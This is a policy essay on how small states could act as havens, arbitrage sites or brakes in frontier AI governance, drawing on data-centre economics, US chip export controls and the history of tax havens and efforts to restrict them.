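# Small states in frontier AI governance: havens, arbitrage sites and brakes

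## What frontier AI needs from a place, and what a small state can offer or refuse

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the work of training and running them. A handful of companies build these models, most of them American (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known) and most of the rest Chinese. But the models run in data centres, and every data centre needs land and electricity from some country. A few of those countries are very small. Iceland sells data centres electricity, Singapore trades in chips and rents out computing, Ireland houses the European offices of many American technology firms, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is building one of the largest AI sites in the world. Governments have begun to write rules to limit severe harm from frontier AI, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or a loss of human control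 over the systems. Whether small countries weaken or strengthen those rules depends a good deal on what developers need from a place and how easily they can find it elsewhere.

### What goes into a data centre

Frontier AI mainly needs compute, the processing capacity of specialised chips. Developers use it to train models and to run them. Training builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, over a vast body of text and practice tasks. Inference runs the finished model to answer users or do work. Both require a building full of chips with uninterrupted power and cooling, as well as land, fibre-optic links to the outside world and a great deal of money. Developers also need planning consent, approval for a grid connection and, in many countries, an export licence, which is government permission to ship a controlled item (here advanced American AI chips) to a given buyer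 or country.

Developers now plan AI data centers that would use several gigawatts of power. One gigawatt is the output of a typical nuclear power plant, and Iceland's power stations together produce a little over two on average.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries over a twelve-year life to find which of these inputs decides where companies build. Chips and other computing equipment make up 70 to 80 per cent of the upfront cost and sell for much the same price everywhere, so cheap land and labour change little. Electricity comes to less than a tenth of annual revenue in the United States. Delay costs more. On a US site worth roughly $10 billion over its life, a one-year delay reduces that value by about $543 million, compared with $441 million for a doubling of the electricity price and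 $338 million for the loss of the usual state tax breaks. A hot climate costs only $60 million, which helps to explain why companies consider building in deserts. The paper estimates that going from project approval to first operation takes 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany.

The paper calls its conclusions tentative because much of the relevant data is proprietary, and 100 megawatts is now well below the scale of frontier training. Of the small countries named above, only the UAE is among its ten. Still, the ordering suggests that a small country's best offer is a quick connection to a lot of power, and that cheap power is a weak offer if the wait for a connection is long.

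A small state can host AI training almost regardless of its location. The chips exchange results at every step, so they need very fast links to one another, but no outside user is waiting for a reply. The finished model is a file. A model with a trillion weights, at one or two bytes each, takes up one or two terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second line can send off an island in under three minutes.

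Inference is harder than training to locate far from users, because they are often waiting for the result. Light in glass fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so each 1,000 kilometres between user and chip adds at least 10 milliseconds to the round trip. This delay hardly matters for a written answer expected in a few seconds or for an AI agent that will spend hours on a piece of software, but it matters for live speech, and more for robots and financial trading. Some inference must also stay in the user's country because the law bars a hospital or ministry from sending its data abroad. A remote country can therefore compete for training and a fair share of inference, but it will struggle to win the rest, however cheap its electricity.

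### Where the compute is now

Most AI compute is in the United States. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 estimate, based largely on customs records, that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries together had the remaining 18 per cent or so. The European Union had less than 5 per cent of high-performance AI compute in 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

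A country can host AI chips that foreign companies own and foreign customers use. Epoch AI estimated from chip purchases that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and some of those chips are abroad. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, because customers can reach many machines through cloud services. The same caution applies to any map of AI compute by location. Using chips over a network while they stay in a data centre in another country is called remote access.

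These shares could change. Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI (2026), put world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as the common unit) and its growth at 3.3 times a year since 2022. If that pace holds, more than nine-tenths of the compute in use two years from now has yet to be built, and its owners still have to find sites for it. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announcements of 5 gigawatts in the UAE and 3.5 in Saudi Arabia, yet it projects that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will hold only about 11 per cent of compute by the end of the decade. Epoch AI's customs figures imply that these countries already hold at least that much, so the two counts evidently differ in method, and neither is strong evidence for the smaller shares.

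### Which countries count as small

A small state here means a country that has no frontier developer or advanced chip industry of its own and whose home market developers could do without. Population is only a rough guide. Iceland has about 400,000 people, Qatar about 3 million, Ireland 5.5 million, Singapore 6 million and the UAE about 11 million, most of them foreign workers.

Iceland and Qatar fit the definition easily. Singapore and Ireland fit only because it says "of its own", since their advanced chip plants belong to American companies. Micron makes memory chips in Singapore, and Intel makes processors at Leixlip, outside Dublin. Ireland is also a harder case because it belongs to the European Union. Developers could do without 5.5 million Irish customers, but few would give up a market of 450 million. The UAE is the hardest of the five to classify. Institutes in Abu Dhabi have trained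 their own models, though well behind the frontier, and its state funds are rich enough to matter to developers as investors. It counts as small here because the leading companies could still lose its customers without much harm.

Taiwan and the Netherlands do not count as small states here, although neither is big. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and the Dutch company ASML makes machines that TSMC cannot do without. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, calls such positions chokepoints and judges them valuable to their holders in almost every future he considers. A country that offers a site and some electricity does not hold a chokepoint, since other countries have these too.

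Like the UAE, Saudi Arabia can offer energy and state capital, and it needs American chips just as badly. But it is larger, with around 35 million people and a seat in the G20. Size is a likely reason if Saudi Arabia obtains terms that the UAE cannot, and probably matters less than one would think if it doesn't.

### What a refusal costs each side

Leverage is the loss a state can impose on a developer or a larger state by refusing, withdrawing or attaching conditions, and it depends mostly on the alternatives each side has. Suppose a data centre is worth V₁ at the developer's preferred site and V₂ at the next best. The developer will accept conditions that cost less than V₁ − V₂ and leave if they cost more. The host will hold out for a condition only if it values the condition more than the taxes, power sales and goodwill it would lose if the developer left.

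In the Carnegie model's default case, a data centre in the UAE is worth about 3.5 per cent more than one in the United States, or some $350 million on $10 billion. If the United States is the next best site, that is roughly the most that taxes and safety inspections in Abu Dhabi could add to the cost of a 100-megawatt project before the developer did better in Texas. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a prolonged war in the Gulf would erase this margin and put the UAE 7.8 per cent behind the United States. They also find that a 5 per cent rise in revenue adds about 8.5 per cent to a data centre's value, more than twice the UAE's advantage as a location. Large states therefore have more to offer developers, because access to their customers is worth more than access to a site.

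Once an investment is built and cannot be moved, bargaining power shifts from the investor to the host country. Political economists call this the obsolescing bargain, and mines and oil wells are the textbook cases. Data centres fit only in part. A 100-megawatt centre with current chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so a government that could switch it off for two months could cause a loss larger than the whole premium for the site. The substation and cooling plant cannot be moved, but they account for the smaller share of the cost. The chips can be flown out, and they need replacing every three to six years anyway. A host that seized a data centre or demanded more from its owner would soon need new American chips, and the US government's permission to get them.

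### Haven, arbitrage site, brake

A haven is a jurisdiction that attracts foreign activity by offering lighter rules, secrecy or exemption from other states' law. One modern form of exemption is the data embassy, where servers in one country stay under another country's law by agreement. Estonia has one in Luxembourg. An arbitrage site is a place where companies lawfully do what is restricted or more expensive elsewhere, whether or not its government sought that role. A brake is a state that slows or changes frontier AI development through refusal, conditions or enforcement.

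A single country can be a haven, an arbitrage site and a brake, so these labels should not be applied to whole countries. Singapore's government has long acted as a haven by offering selected multinationals tax rates well below the ordinary one. Singapore also became an arbitrage site when Chinese firms that could not buy the best American chips gained access to them through data centres there and in neighbouring countries, a loophole covered in CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026). From 2019 to 2022, the government acted as a brake when it stopped approving new data centres because they took too much land and power. Tax, the chip trade and building permits are separate channels, and a country's role in one is little guide to its role in the others.

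A further role is the holdout, a state that stays outside an agreement and may profit from the restraint of those inside. No binding international agreement to limit frontier AI exists today, so this role is hypothetical for now.

### Three ways to reach a developer

Territorial jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over what happens within its borders. For example, the Irish authorities can refuse planning permission for a data centre near Dublin regardless of who owns it or what it is for.

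Nationality jurisdiction is a state's authority over its own citizens and companies wherever they act. In June 2026 Anthropic had just extended Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, as Winter-Levy recounts, the US government directed the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. The government later lifted the restriction. The fifteen partners had no legal means of stopping either decision.

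A market-access rule binds whoever sells into a market, wherever the product was made. The European Union's AI Act, for example, covers a company that offers a model to Europeans even if every chip the company uses is in Texas.

Small states fully have the first power, over activity on their territory. They formally have the second, over companies headquartered there, but no frontier developer is based in a small state, so they have little to use it on. The third, over access to their market, is worth much only to a country that shares a large market, as Ireland does. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) shows how much a country's role in the AI supply chain can differ depending on whether one counts its companies or its territory. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in the chain, while activity on Swiss soil accounts for one. Vietnamese companies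 hold one, while Vietnam's territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of link gives a government control by itself.

### Safety rules, and the export controls that are not safety rules

A safety regime is a set of binding or voluntary rules to limit severe harm from frontier AI. Most are still voluntary. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, counted twelve companies that published or updated their own safety frameworks in 2025, and found only a few jurisdictions turning such practices into law. The main rules at the end of 2026 are these:

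- **California.** SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.
- **European Union.** The AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents.
- **South Korea.** The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places risk-management duties on models above a threshold of training compute.
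- **China.** Companies must pass a security assessment and file with the regulator before they offer many generative AI services to the public. Control of content is a large part of the purpose.
- **New York and Illinois.** Both have passed laws close to California's that start on 1 January 2027. Illinois adds compulsory outside audits from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).
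- **United States, federal.** An executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary assessments and ruled out compulsory licensing before release.

None of these is the work of a small state acting alone, and they are all fairly light. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the Californian approach as one that trusts companies to design their own precautions and has public bodies check their claims, partly to gather evidence for later laws. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that nothing in this approach sets a standard a model must meet before release. A haven would at present free AI developers from paperwork more than from any hard limit.

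Export controls are much heavier and serve a different purpose, which is to protect national security by restricting who may have the chips. The US rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes a rule that the US Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026, to take effect on publication in the Federal Register. Under the rule, suppliers need a licence for any data centre in the world that serves companies headquartered in China above a total of 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s, which is a tiny installation by current standards. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to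 Singapore and four other countries, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports.

None of those conditions concerns how carefully a developer trains its models. An American developer could use the exemption with no safety plan, but even an excellent plan would not qualify a Chinese one. A small state may therefore fully enforce US chip rules without asking the developers it hosts anything about safety.

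The line between safety regulation and export control has blurred once, in the June 2026 order against Anthropic. The order required an export licence for the models themselves, the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that it came after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards. The order responded to this safety concern as an export control would, by restricting foreigners' access to the models, and did not require anyone to repair the safeguards.

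## How small countries became tax havens

Small countries have drawn foreign companies with lighter rules before, and corporate tax is the best-documented case. A tax haven charges foreign companies little or no tax on their profits. Multinationals book profits there that they earned elsewhere, a practice economists call profit shifting, much of which is legal. This history is relevant to AI because it helps explain why small countries in particular try to attract companies this way, and what they need to succeed.

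### The arithmetic of a small base

A government that cuts its tax rate collects less on the profits it already taxes but gains revenue from any profits the lower rate attracts. Let B be the profits already taxed at home, t₀ the old rate, t₁ the new one and F the foreign profits that arrive. Revenue rises if t₁(B + F) > t₀B, which means F > B(t₀ − t₁)/t₁. The inflow a country needs is proportional to its home base, but the world's supply of mobile profits is the same for every country, so a small country needs to attract a smaller share of it to gain from the same cut.

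According to *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022), companies in France reported profits of $188 billion in 2015, and companies in Iceland reported about $2 billion. Suppose both countries tax profits at 30 per cent and are considering a cut to 10 per cent.

| $ billion | France | Iceland |
|---|---|---|
| Home profits | 188 | 2 |
| Revenue at 30 per cent | 56.4 | 0.6 |
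| Revenue at 10 per cent, no inflow | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| Foreign profits needed to break even | 376 | 4 |

To break even after the cut, France would have to attract about three-fifths of the $616 billion in profits that multinationals shifted to havens worldwide that year, while Iceland would need less than 1 per cent. If Iceland attracted a full 1 per cent, its revenue would rise from $600 million to roughly $820 million. If anything, this calculation understates France's difficulty, because other large countries would be unlikely to let it take their tax base without responding.

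Some havens avoid losing tax from local firms by keeping them on the ordinary rate and offering a lower one to foreigners, as Singapore has done with selected multinationals. Others have charged no corporate tax, so foreign investment cannot replace the lost corporate tax revenue, and they rely on other sources such as licence fees, payroll taxes and import duties. Tax havens in general do not seem short of money. The economist James Hines found that government averaged 25 per cent of GDP in tax havens, against 20 per cent for the world as a whole, although countries that small and rich would normally have even larger governments.

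Ireland's corporate tax rate is low but well above zero. *Ireland identified as one of world's top tax havens* (The Irish Times, 2023) puts the country's corporate tax revenue at €4,500 per inhabitant in 2022, five times as much as in France or Germany. *More Revenue and More Concentration* (Cronin, 2025) reports that receipts reached €28.1 billion in 2024.

Wilson (2014), in *Tax Havens in a World of Competing Countries*, gives another reason for small countries to keep taxes low, which applies to factories as well as to paper profits. A small country cannot affect what capital earns elsewhere, so investors will not accept a lower return in that country. If it taxes them, they invest less until the return on what remains covers the tax, and local workers bear the cost in lower wages. When a large country raises its tax, enough capital leaves to lower returns elsewhere, so some investors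 stay. In a two-country model with a big enough difference in size, tax competition leaves the small country better off and the large one worse off than they would be without it.

None of this automatically makes a small country a haven. Tørsløv and colleagues estimate that the profits companies shifted out of Iceland equalled 20 per cent of those reported there, the highest share of any country they list.

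### Why havens tend to be well governed

*Which countries become tax havens?* (Dharmapala and Hines, 2009) compared the quality of governance in 41 havens, taken from an established list, with that in other countries. Each country's score was the mean of five indices covering political voice, stability, government effectiveness, the rule of law and control of corruption. A sixth index, regulatory quality, was left out because some of its underlying surveys included questions about taxes. On this scale, the world average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Havens averaged 0.73, compared with −0.13 for other countries.

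Havens are also richer than other countries, and rich countries tend to be better governed, so income alone might account for the gap. Dharmapala and Hines tested this with a probit regression, a method for yes-or-no outcomes, on 208 countries and territories, controlling for income, population, region, United Nations membership, access to the sea and distance from the main exporters of capital. Governance still predicted which countries were havens. For a typical country of under a million people, a rise in the governance score from 0 (about Brazil's level) to 1 (about Portugal's) increased the probability of being a haven from 26 per cent to roughly 61 per cent. This much-quoted estimate rests on only 56 small countries and territories and is of borderline statistical significance, though the result for the full sample is firmer.

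Dharmapala and Hines argue that a low tax rate attracts little investment unless investors trust the government not to raise it later, take their money through new regulations or seize their assets. A badly governed country can pass the same tax law as Luxembourg, but few investors will rely on it. Dharmapala and Hines tested this on American companies' investments in 55 countries. In the better-governed half, a tax rate one percentage point lower was associated with about 6 per cent more investment. In the rest, they found no detectable relationship.

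The direction of causation is harder to establish. Countries rarely gain or lose haven status, so there are few before-and-after cases to compare, and the money a haven attracts might pay for better courts and officials. Dharmapala and Hines show that bureaucratic efficiency in the early 1980s predicts haven status in 2004, but the havens on their list were already havens by the early 1980s. In a master's thesis, Flystveit and Oyna replaced the yes-or-no list with a graded index of financial secrecy and found no clear causal chain from governance. But secrecy appeals to individuals hiding money as well as to companies avoiding tax, so their result may concern a somewhat different business.

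### How much profit moved

Havens do not publish a figure for shifted profits, so Tørsløv and colleagues inferred one from wages. In Ireland in 2015, foreign firms booked about $8 of profit for every dollar they paid in wages, while local firms made about 68 cents. In most countries that are not havens, foreign firms are slightly less profitable than local ones. The authors assume that without profit shifting, foreign firms in a haven would be as profitable as local firms, and they count the excess as shifted:

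shifted profits = foreign firms' wages × (foreign profit per dollar of wages − local profit per dollar of wages)

This comes to $106 billion for Ireland, more than for any other country. Singapore follows with $70 billion, Switzerland with $58 billion and the Netherlands with $57 billion. The world total of $616 billion was 36 per cent of the profits multinationals booked outside their home countries.

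Foreign firms in Ireland might also earn more because they use more machinery or do more research. But the paper estimates that differences in capital intensity explain at most a tenth of the excess profitability in havens, and only 8 per cent of the research staff of American companies' foreign affiliates worked there. A separate estimate of shifted profits, based on the unusually large royalties, service fees and interest that havens receive from abroad, came to $646 billion. The share of profits shifted is 22 per cent when the most cautious assumptions are combined and 43 per cent when the least cautious are. Ireland's figure stays between $84 billion and $118 billion, but Singapore's ranges from $20 billion to $93 billion, so Singapore's rank is much less certain.

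Critics have disputed these measurements. Blouin and Robinson pointed out in 2019 that some American statistics count the same income again each time it passes up a chain of holding companies. Tørsløv and colleagues reply that they use a different series, which leaves out income received from subsidiaries. This seems to answer the objection for their own figures. A bigger problem is that American statisticians record more profits of US companies in Ireland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands than those countries record themselves. Tørsløv and colleagues trust the American figures, and using the havens' own would cut the world total by 18 per cent.

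The Tax Foundation's *The "Missing Profits of Nations" Mistakes Tax Competition for Tax Evasion* makes a different complaint about the 2018 working paper. The think tank attributes much of the result for Ireland and its neighbours to patent boxes, which are low tax rates on income from patents and similar property. This is a fair objection to any suggestion that the companies broke the law, but a weaker objection to the estimate itself, because a patent box gives a company a reason to hold its patents in Ireland even if it did the research elsewhere.

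Gidron, Wier and Zucman, in *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, extend the series in both directions and estimate that companies shifted 4 per cent of their foreign profits to havens in 1975, 22 per cent in 1998 and 34 per cent, or $1,038 billion, in 2023. The share peaked just before 2018 and then fell slightly as large states tightened their rules. Ireland was still the largest destination in 2023, with $184 billion. The estimates for years before 2015 are rougher because they are based on the assumption that American companies' share of the shifting never changed.

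Large states also helped tax havens grow. In the mid-1990s the US government adopted the "check-the-box" regulations, which made it easier for American companies to move profits from other high-tax countries into havens. By 2015 American companies accounted for about half of all shifted profits, but only 23 per cent of the total was shifted out of the United States. European governments therefore bore much of the loss in tax revenue, so the US government had less reason to object.

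### Whether havens harm other countries

*Tax competition with parasitic tax havens* (Slemrod and Wilson, 2009) treats havens as sellers of a service that helps companies hide income from tax authorities. In the core of the model, as given in Wilson's later article, an investment in a high-tax country must earn R = r + T + D, where r is the return investors require after tax, T is the tax actually paid and D is the amount spent on avoiding the rest. When the government raises its rate, companies spend more on avoidance, so T and D rise together and more capital leaves than the tax alone would drive out. Governments therefore set lower rates than they would otherwise choose.

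In this model, the smaller countries choose to become havens, and every non-haven country gains if havens disappear. Slemrod and Wilson also find that abolishing a few of the larger havens would benefit every country, including the remaining havens, which could charge more for their services.

Hong and Smart's *In praise of tax havens* (2006) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, a government wants to tax foreign investors more lightly than local business owners, because the investors can leave more easily. It cannot tell the two apart, so it must charge them the same rate. Only the multinationals have subsidiaries in havens, so havens reduce their taxes without reducing those of local owners.

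Suppose a multinational finances a share b of its investment with loans from its own subsidiary in a haven, and deducts the interest from its taxable profits. The investment must then earn ρ = r(1 − bt)/(1 − t) before tax, where r is the return investors require after tax and t is the tax rate. If r is 10 per cent and t is 30 per cent, a foreign project has to earn 14.3 per cent without a haven, but only 12.1 per cent if the haven subsidiary lends half the money. The government could then raise its tax rate to 46 per cent before foreign investors again needed to earn 14.3 per cent, and it would collect far more from the local owners. Tax planning also has costs, so Hong and Smart think a government should limit it but never eliminate it.

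Slemrod and Wilson model many countries competing for capital, each able to tax wages separately, while Hong and Smart model one country that relies on a single corporate tax to redistribute income. Hong and Smart's model implies that tax rates below 50 per cent should rise as havens spread. In 2006 they noted that effective tax rates on new investment had not fallen. But the average statutory rate fell from 49 per cent in 1985 to 24 per cent in 2018, and Gidron and colleagues report that the effective global rate fell from 27 per cent in 1967 to 20 per cent in 2023. Both declines fit Slemrod and Wilson's model better, although governments competing for real factories would also have cut their rates. Hong and Smart have more support on investment. They cite research by Desai and colleagues showing that American multinationals with a subsidiary in a haven invest more in neighbouring countries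 that are not havens.

The case for tax havens does not apply well to AI safety rules. A government can tolerate lower taxes on mobile companies because it can raise the lost revenue from someone else. But if the most mobile developers escape safety rules, their models may be the ones that most need regulating, and any harm could reach the country that wrote the rules.

### What separates profits from compute

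Companies shift profits by adjusting the prices their subsidiaries charge one another, by lending between subsidiaries, and by moving the ownership of patents, trademarks and algorithms. None of this requires a factory, so a company with an office in a haven can book ten times as much profit there without using any more of the haven's land or electricity. In Puerto Rico, which has since suffered repeated blackouts, foreign firms booked about $16 of profit per dollar of wages in 2015.

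Chips and power stations cannot be relocated through paperwork alone. The 5 gigawatts announced for the UAE would take more than twice the average output of all Iceland's power stations, and signing a contract does not make that much power available immediately. Outsiders can also follow the construction of a large data centre through customs records and satellite images, while a transfer of patents may leave little public trace.

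A data centre also uses electricity that residents or their industries might want, whereas foreign profits booked in the country take nothing from them. The small-base argument therefore applies only partly to AI. A country with no frontier developer gives up little by relaxing safety rules, since it has few developers to regulate, but it may give up a good deal by committing its power supply.

Remote access narrows the difference. A customer in Jakarta or San Francisco can rent chips in Malaysia and later switch to another provider without shipping anything. The owner of a finished model can also assign it to a subsidiary in a haven, like any other algorithm. A developer could train a model in one country, hold the rights in a second and sell access from a third. But unlike registering shell companies, renting out chips is limited by physical capacity. When the machines are full, new customers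 have to wait or outbid existing ones.

A small state that wanted to become a haven for frontier compute would have to meet several conditions:

1. It needs plenty of reliable power and a grid connection as fast as developers can get elsewhere.
2. It needs a lasting supply of advanced chips, and so the US government's continued permission.
3. Investors must trust its government not to seize the site, cut the power or rewrite the terms. The trust that Dharmapala and Hines found behind successful tax havens matters even more here, because the owner cannot take the substation away.
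4. Foreign customers must be free to use the machines remotely over fast links. The American rule of November 2026 already restricts this for companies headquartered in China.
5. It must offer relief from something expensive. Today's light safety rules hardly qualify, but a binding cap on training would.
6. The relief has to hold against other states' nationality jurisdiction and market-access rules, a difficulty that HavenCo, which began hosting data on a sea fort off England in 2000, could not remove by choosing a remote site.

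With enough money, some small states could provide their own electricity, courts and cables for a compute haven, but not their own chips. Tax havens needed no comparable supply from the countries whose revenue they took, whereas a US government that wanted to close a compute haven could begin by refusing the next export licence for its chips.

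## How large states restricted tax havens and ship registries

Large states first pressed tax havens to change their laws. In 1998 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, published criteria for identifying a haven: little or no tax, opaque rules, no exchange of information with foreign tax authorities, and no requirement that companies do real business there. Two years later it listed 35 jurisdictions and threatened countermeasures against any that refused to reform.

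OECD members were divided from the start. Switzerland and Luxembourg abstained from the organisation's 1998 report, and in 2001 the US Treasury withdrew its support for any attempt to influence other countries' tax rates. The OECD then narrowed its demands to transparency and exchange of information. A haven could leave the blacklist by promising to comply, and by 2002 only seven remained on it. Few of these promises led to treaties. Elsayyad and Konrad (2010), in *Fighting Multiple Tax Havens*, count only 100 information agreements between OECD countries and the financial centres from 2000 to April 2009. They also cite a 2008 study by Robert Kudrle, who found no significant effect of the OECD project on foreign investment in the Cayman Islands or a wider group of havens.

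### The treaties of 2009

The financial crisis left rich governments short of revenue and less patient with tax havens. In April 2009 the G20 threatened 42 havens with economic sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties to exchange bank information. All 42 agreed within five days, and by the end of the year havens had signed more than 300 such treaties.

The treaties were weak in two ways. A tax authority could request information only about a named person, and only if it already had a well-documented suspicion. The United States made just 894 requests under more than 80 treaties between 2006 and 2010, although one Swiss bank had admitted to having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Havens could also count treaties with one another towards the 12 they needed, and almost a third of the treaties they signed in 2009 were with other havens.

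Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, tested what the treaties did to the money. The Bank for International Settlements gave them confidential quarterly figures, from the end of 2003 to mid-2011, on how much the residents of each country held in the banks of 13 havens. They could therefore follow French deposits in Switzerland before and after the French-Swiss treaty and compare them with deposits between countries that had signed nothing. Their basic equation is:

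log(deposits) = constant + β × (1 if the two countries have a treaty, otherwise 0) + pair effect + quarter effect + error

The pair effect controls for anything constant between two countries, such as distance or a common language, and the quarter effect controls for events that affected all countries, such as the financial crisis. The estimate of β was −0.116, so a treaty reduced deposits by about 11 per cent. Some deposits belong to companies that the treaties do not affect, so if tax evaders own half the money, their deposits fell by roughly 22 per cent.

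Little of this money seems to have returned to its owners' home countries. Total deposits in havens stayed at about $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011, but moved between havens. Cyprus signed two treaties that met the OECD's standard and its deposits grew by 60 per cent, while Guernsey signed 19 and lost 15 per cent. The regressions show the same pattern. Each additional treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2 per cent in every haven with which it still had no treaty, but did not raise them in havens with which it had one.

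Johannesen and Zucman checked whether the havens that signed treaties were declining as financial centres. This seems unlikely, because deposits from foreign banks, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, did not fall after a treaty. The evidence that deposits shifted to other havens is weaker than the evidence that treaties reduced deposits. When they allowed for everything that might have changed in each country and each haven from year to year, they still found a modest fall in deposits but could no longer detect the shift.

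Few evaders seem to have left their money offshore and started paying tax on it. In Switzerland, the one haven with direct figures, Europeans declared only 10 to 20 per cent of the interest they earned, and this share rose no faster for countries with a treaty than for those without. The OECD counted almost €14 billion in extra tax from offshore account holders between 2009 and 2011. Johannesen and Zucman infer that people disclosed about $350 billion of assets, while households probably held about $6 trillion in havens.

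### The last haven

Elsayyad and Konrad explain why closing havens one at a time is difficult. In their model, a high-tax country pays two havens to stop hiding its residents' capital. Some residents never move their capital, some will use only one of the havens, and the rest choose whichever is cheaper.

Suppose residents own $1,000 billion, of which $800 billion always stays at home. Havens A and B each have $50 billion of loyal capital, and the other $100 billion goes to whichever haven is cheaper. The government taxes capital at 2 per cent, so a haven can charge no more than that. Either haven is sure to earn $1 billion from its loyal customers if it charges the full 2 per cent. Competition for the mobile $100 billion drives fees down until, on average, neither haven earns more than $1 billion.

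If A closes, B no longer has a competitor. It can charge 2 per cent on its own $50 billion and on the mobile $100 billion, so its income rises from $1 billion to $3 billion. It will now demand $3 billion to close.

| $ billion | Tax collected | Fees to havens | Payments to close havens | Government keeps | Residents pay in tax and fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both havens open | 16 | 2 | 0 | 16 | 18 |
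| Only A closed | 17 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 20 |
| Both closed, one by one | 20 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Both closed at once | 20 | 0 | 2 | 18 | 20 |

Closing only A costs residents $2 billion more and leaves the government no better off. Closing B afterwards does not help, because the payment to B uses up the extra tax. The government gains only if it offers each haven $1 billion on condition that both accept. Neither haven can then be the last one open, so neither can demand the higher price. If a joint offer is impossible, Elsayyad and Konrad recommend starting with the haven that has the most loyal customers. They note that most treaties at the time were with smaller havens.

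In practice, large states threaten havens more often than they pay them. But the threatened penalty must also exceed what the haven would lose by closing, and the last haven would lose the most. The movement of deposits after 2009 fits the model, although Johannesen and Zucman did not measure whether the remaining havens raised their fees.

In Konrad and Stolper's model (*Coordination and the fight against tax havens*, 2016), a haven's willingness to resist international pressure depends on how much the pressure hurts it and how much revenue its investors bring. Investors stay away if they expect the haven to give in, which leaves it with less revenue to defend. A credible campaign could therefore succeed partly because investors expect it to.

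### FATCA and automatic exchange

The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which the US Congress passed in 2010, requires foreign banks to identify their American customers and report their accounts every year. If a bank refuses, anyone paying it interest or dividends from the United States must withhold 30 per cent. A bank that receives $100 million of such income would lose $30 million, far more than most international banks earn from American tax evaders.

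Secrecy laws in many havens prevented banks from complying with the reporting requirement, so the banks themselves had a reason to want those laws changed. More than 100 governments eventually signed agreements that allowed the reporting, mainly because refusal would have cut their banks off from American income.

FATCA served only the US tax authority. In 2014 the OECD adopted a similar system for other countries, the Common Reporting Standard, and the first countries began exchanging data under it in 2017. Banks report foreign customers' balances and income to their own government, which sends the data to the customer's home country each year without waiting for a request. For many shell companies, banks must also identify the owner. In 2009 clients of Swiss banks could hold their accounts through a company in Panama, and almost a quarter of all deposits in havens were recorded as belonging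 to residents of other havens.

More than 100 jurisdictions now take part in automatic exchange, including nearly all the well-known havens. The EU Tax Observatory, a research group in Paris, estimated in 2023 that households still held offshore wealth worth about a tenth of world GDP, but that only about a quarter of it escaped tax, down from nearly all of it before automatic exchange. These rough estimates suggest that automatic exchange achieved much more than the treaties of 2009. It also left a gap, because the United States never joined and sends its partners less information under FATCA than it receives. Elisa Casi and colleagues found in 2020 that foreigners' deposits in the traditional havens fell after the new standard, while deposits in the United States rose.

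### The global minimum tax

Bank reporting does little to stop multinationals from shifting profits, because they mostly do so with the tax authorities' knowledge. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that companies with annual revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits in every country where they earn them. If a company pays less than that in a country, three rules, applied in order, determine which country collects the difference.

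A German group that books €100 million of profit on an island with no corporate tax owes a top-up of about €15 million, less an allowance for staff and physical assets on the island. The island may collect the top-up itself through a domestic top-up tax. If it does not, Germany collects it from the parent company under the income inclusion rule. If Germany had not adopted that rule, other countries where the group operates could collect it under the undertaxed profits rule. The group pays about the same in each case, so the island would only give the revenue to another government by refusing to tax it.

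Havens responded by taxing the profits at home. The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026) reports that Ireland expects €5 billion from the 15 per cent rate the following year and €3 billion a year in the longer term. Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect large gains. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) quotes Guernsey's treasury lead as saying that fewer than 10 per cent of multinationals were leaving the island because of the higher tax.

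By January 2026 more than 65 countries had begun to apply the global minimum tax agreement, according to CBA Newsroom's *OECD's global minimum tax deal update backed by 145 countries* (2026), but the United States had not. President Trump had declared a year earlier that the deal had no force there, and his administration and members of Congress threatened tax and trade penalties against countries that applied it to American companies. On 5 January 2026 the other governments gave way and agreed to exempt groups with an American parent from the income inclusion and undertaxed profits rules. The exemption covers financial years starting in 2026 or later, but these groups still owe any domestic top-up tax in the countries where they operate (EY, 2026).

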